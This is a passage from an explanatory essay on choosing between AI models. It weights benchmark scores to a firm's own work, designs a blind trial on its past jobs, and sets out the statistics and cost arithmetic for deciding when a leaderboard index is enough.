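| Kind of work | X | Y | Share of the firm's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 45 | 10% |
| Spreadsheets | 60 | 60 | 30% |
| Documents | 40 | 75 | 60% |
| Equal weights | 60 | 60 | |
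| The firm's weights | 50 | 67.5 | |

Using its own weights, the firm should expect Y to do better. But these scores come from other people's documents, so the firm picks 100 of last year's jobs at random, in roughly the same mix, and removes customers' names. It runs both models on every job, using the settings it would pay for. Two experienced employees then mark each result as usable or not, without knowing which model produced it.

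Suppose that, of 100 jobs, models X and Y both produce usable work on 40, only Y does on 24, only X does on 10, and neither does on 26. Y succeeds on 64 jobs and X on 50, a lead of 14 points. Only one model succeeds on 34 of the jobs, so the standard error of the lead is about √34/100, or 5.8 points, which is less than half the lead. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about one time in 40. With 20 jobs, the same proportions would give a split of about 5 to 2, which is too likely to arise by chance to support a decision.

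The firm also needs to know what a failure costs. If an employee takes c minutes to check a result and h minutes to do the job by hand when the result is unusable, and the model succeeds with probability p, then

average time per job = c + (1 − p) × h

If checking takes 10 minutes and redoing the work takes an hour, X brings the average time per job down to 40 minutes and Y to 31.6. At a dollar a minute for the employee's time, Y saves $8.40 more per job than X, so X is still the better choice if Y's price per job is more than $8.40 higher. By the same formula, a model that fails often can still be worth using, since here it saves time if it succeeds on more than one job in six. The success rate it needs can be much higher if employees miss errors when they check, because a wrong payment to a customer can cost far more than an hour of the employee's time.

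If the firm's 100 jobs were never online and its contract stops the supplier from training on them, no AI company has prepared for the test. Few public benchmarks have this advantage. Keeping the test secret has little downside, because the people who rely on the result can inspect every item. The firm can also run the same jobs again when a new model comes out, and add newer ones as its work changes.

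### When one number is enough

A trial like this takes skilled people many hours, so no firm will do it for 70 models. An index is good enough for choosing which ones to try. A buyer can trust it more when the gap between two models is large and when the index closely tracks the buyer's work.

Put the index and the quality of work on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and call the correlation between them r. If everything the index misses follows a normal distribution, and two models are d standard deviations apart on the index, then

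chance that the higher-ranked model does better work = Φ(r × d/√(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability.

| Gap on the index, in standard deviations | If r = 0.8 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 79% |
| 1 | 83% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 53% |

Zhu found a correlation of about 0.8 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation between benchmarks and real work may well be lower. If two models' scores differ by two standard deviations, a buyer can usually drop the lower-scoring model without a trial. If they differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, which is closer to the gap between neighbours at the top of a leaderboard, the index is hardly better than a coin toss, and price or speed is a better reason to choose.

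One number is also enough when a bad choice is easy to reverse. Someone who wants help with emails can pick any model near the top and switch next week if it doesn't work well. A firm about to sign a two-year contract should use the index to narrow the field to four or five candidates, then add any specialist model that the index may underrate.
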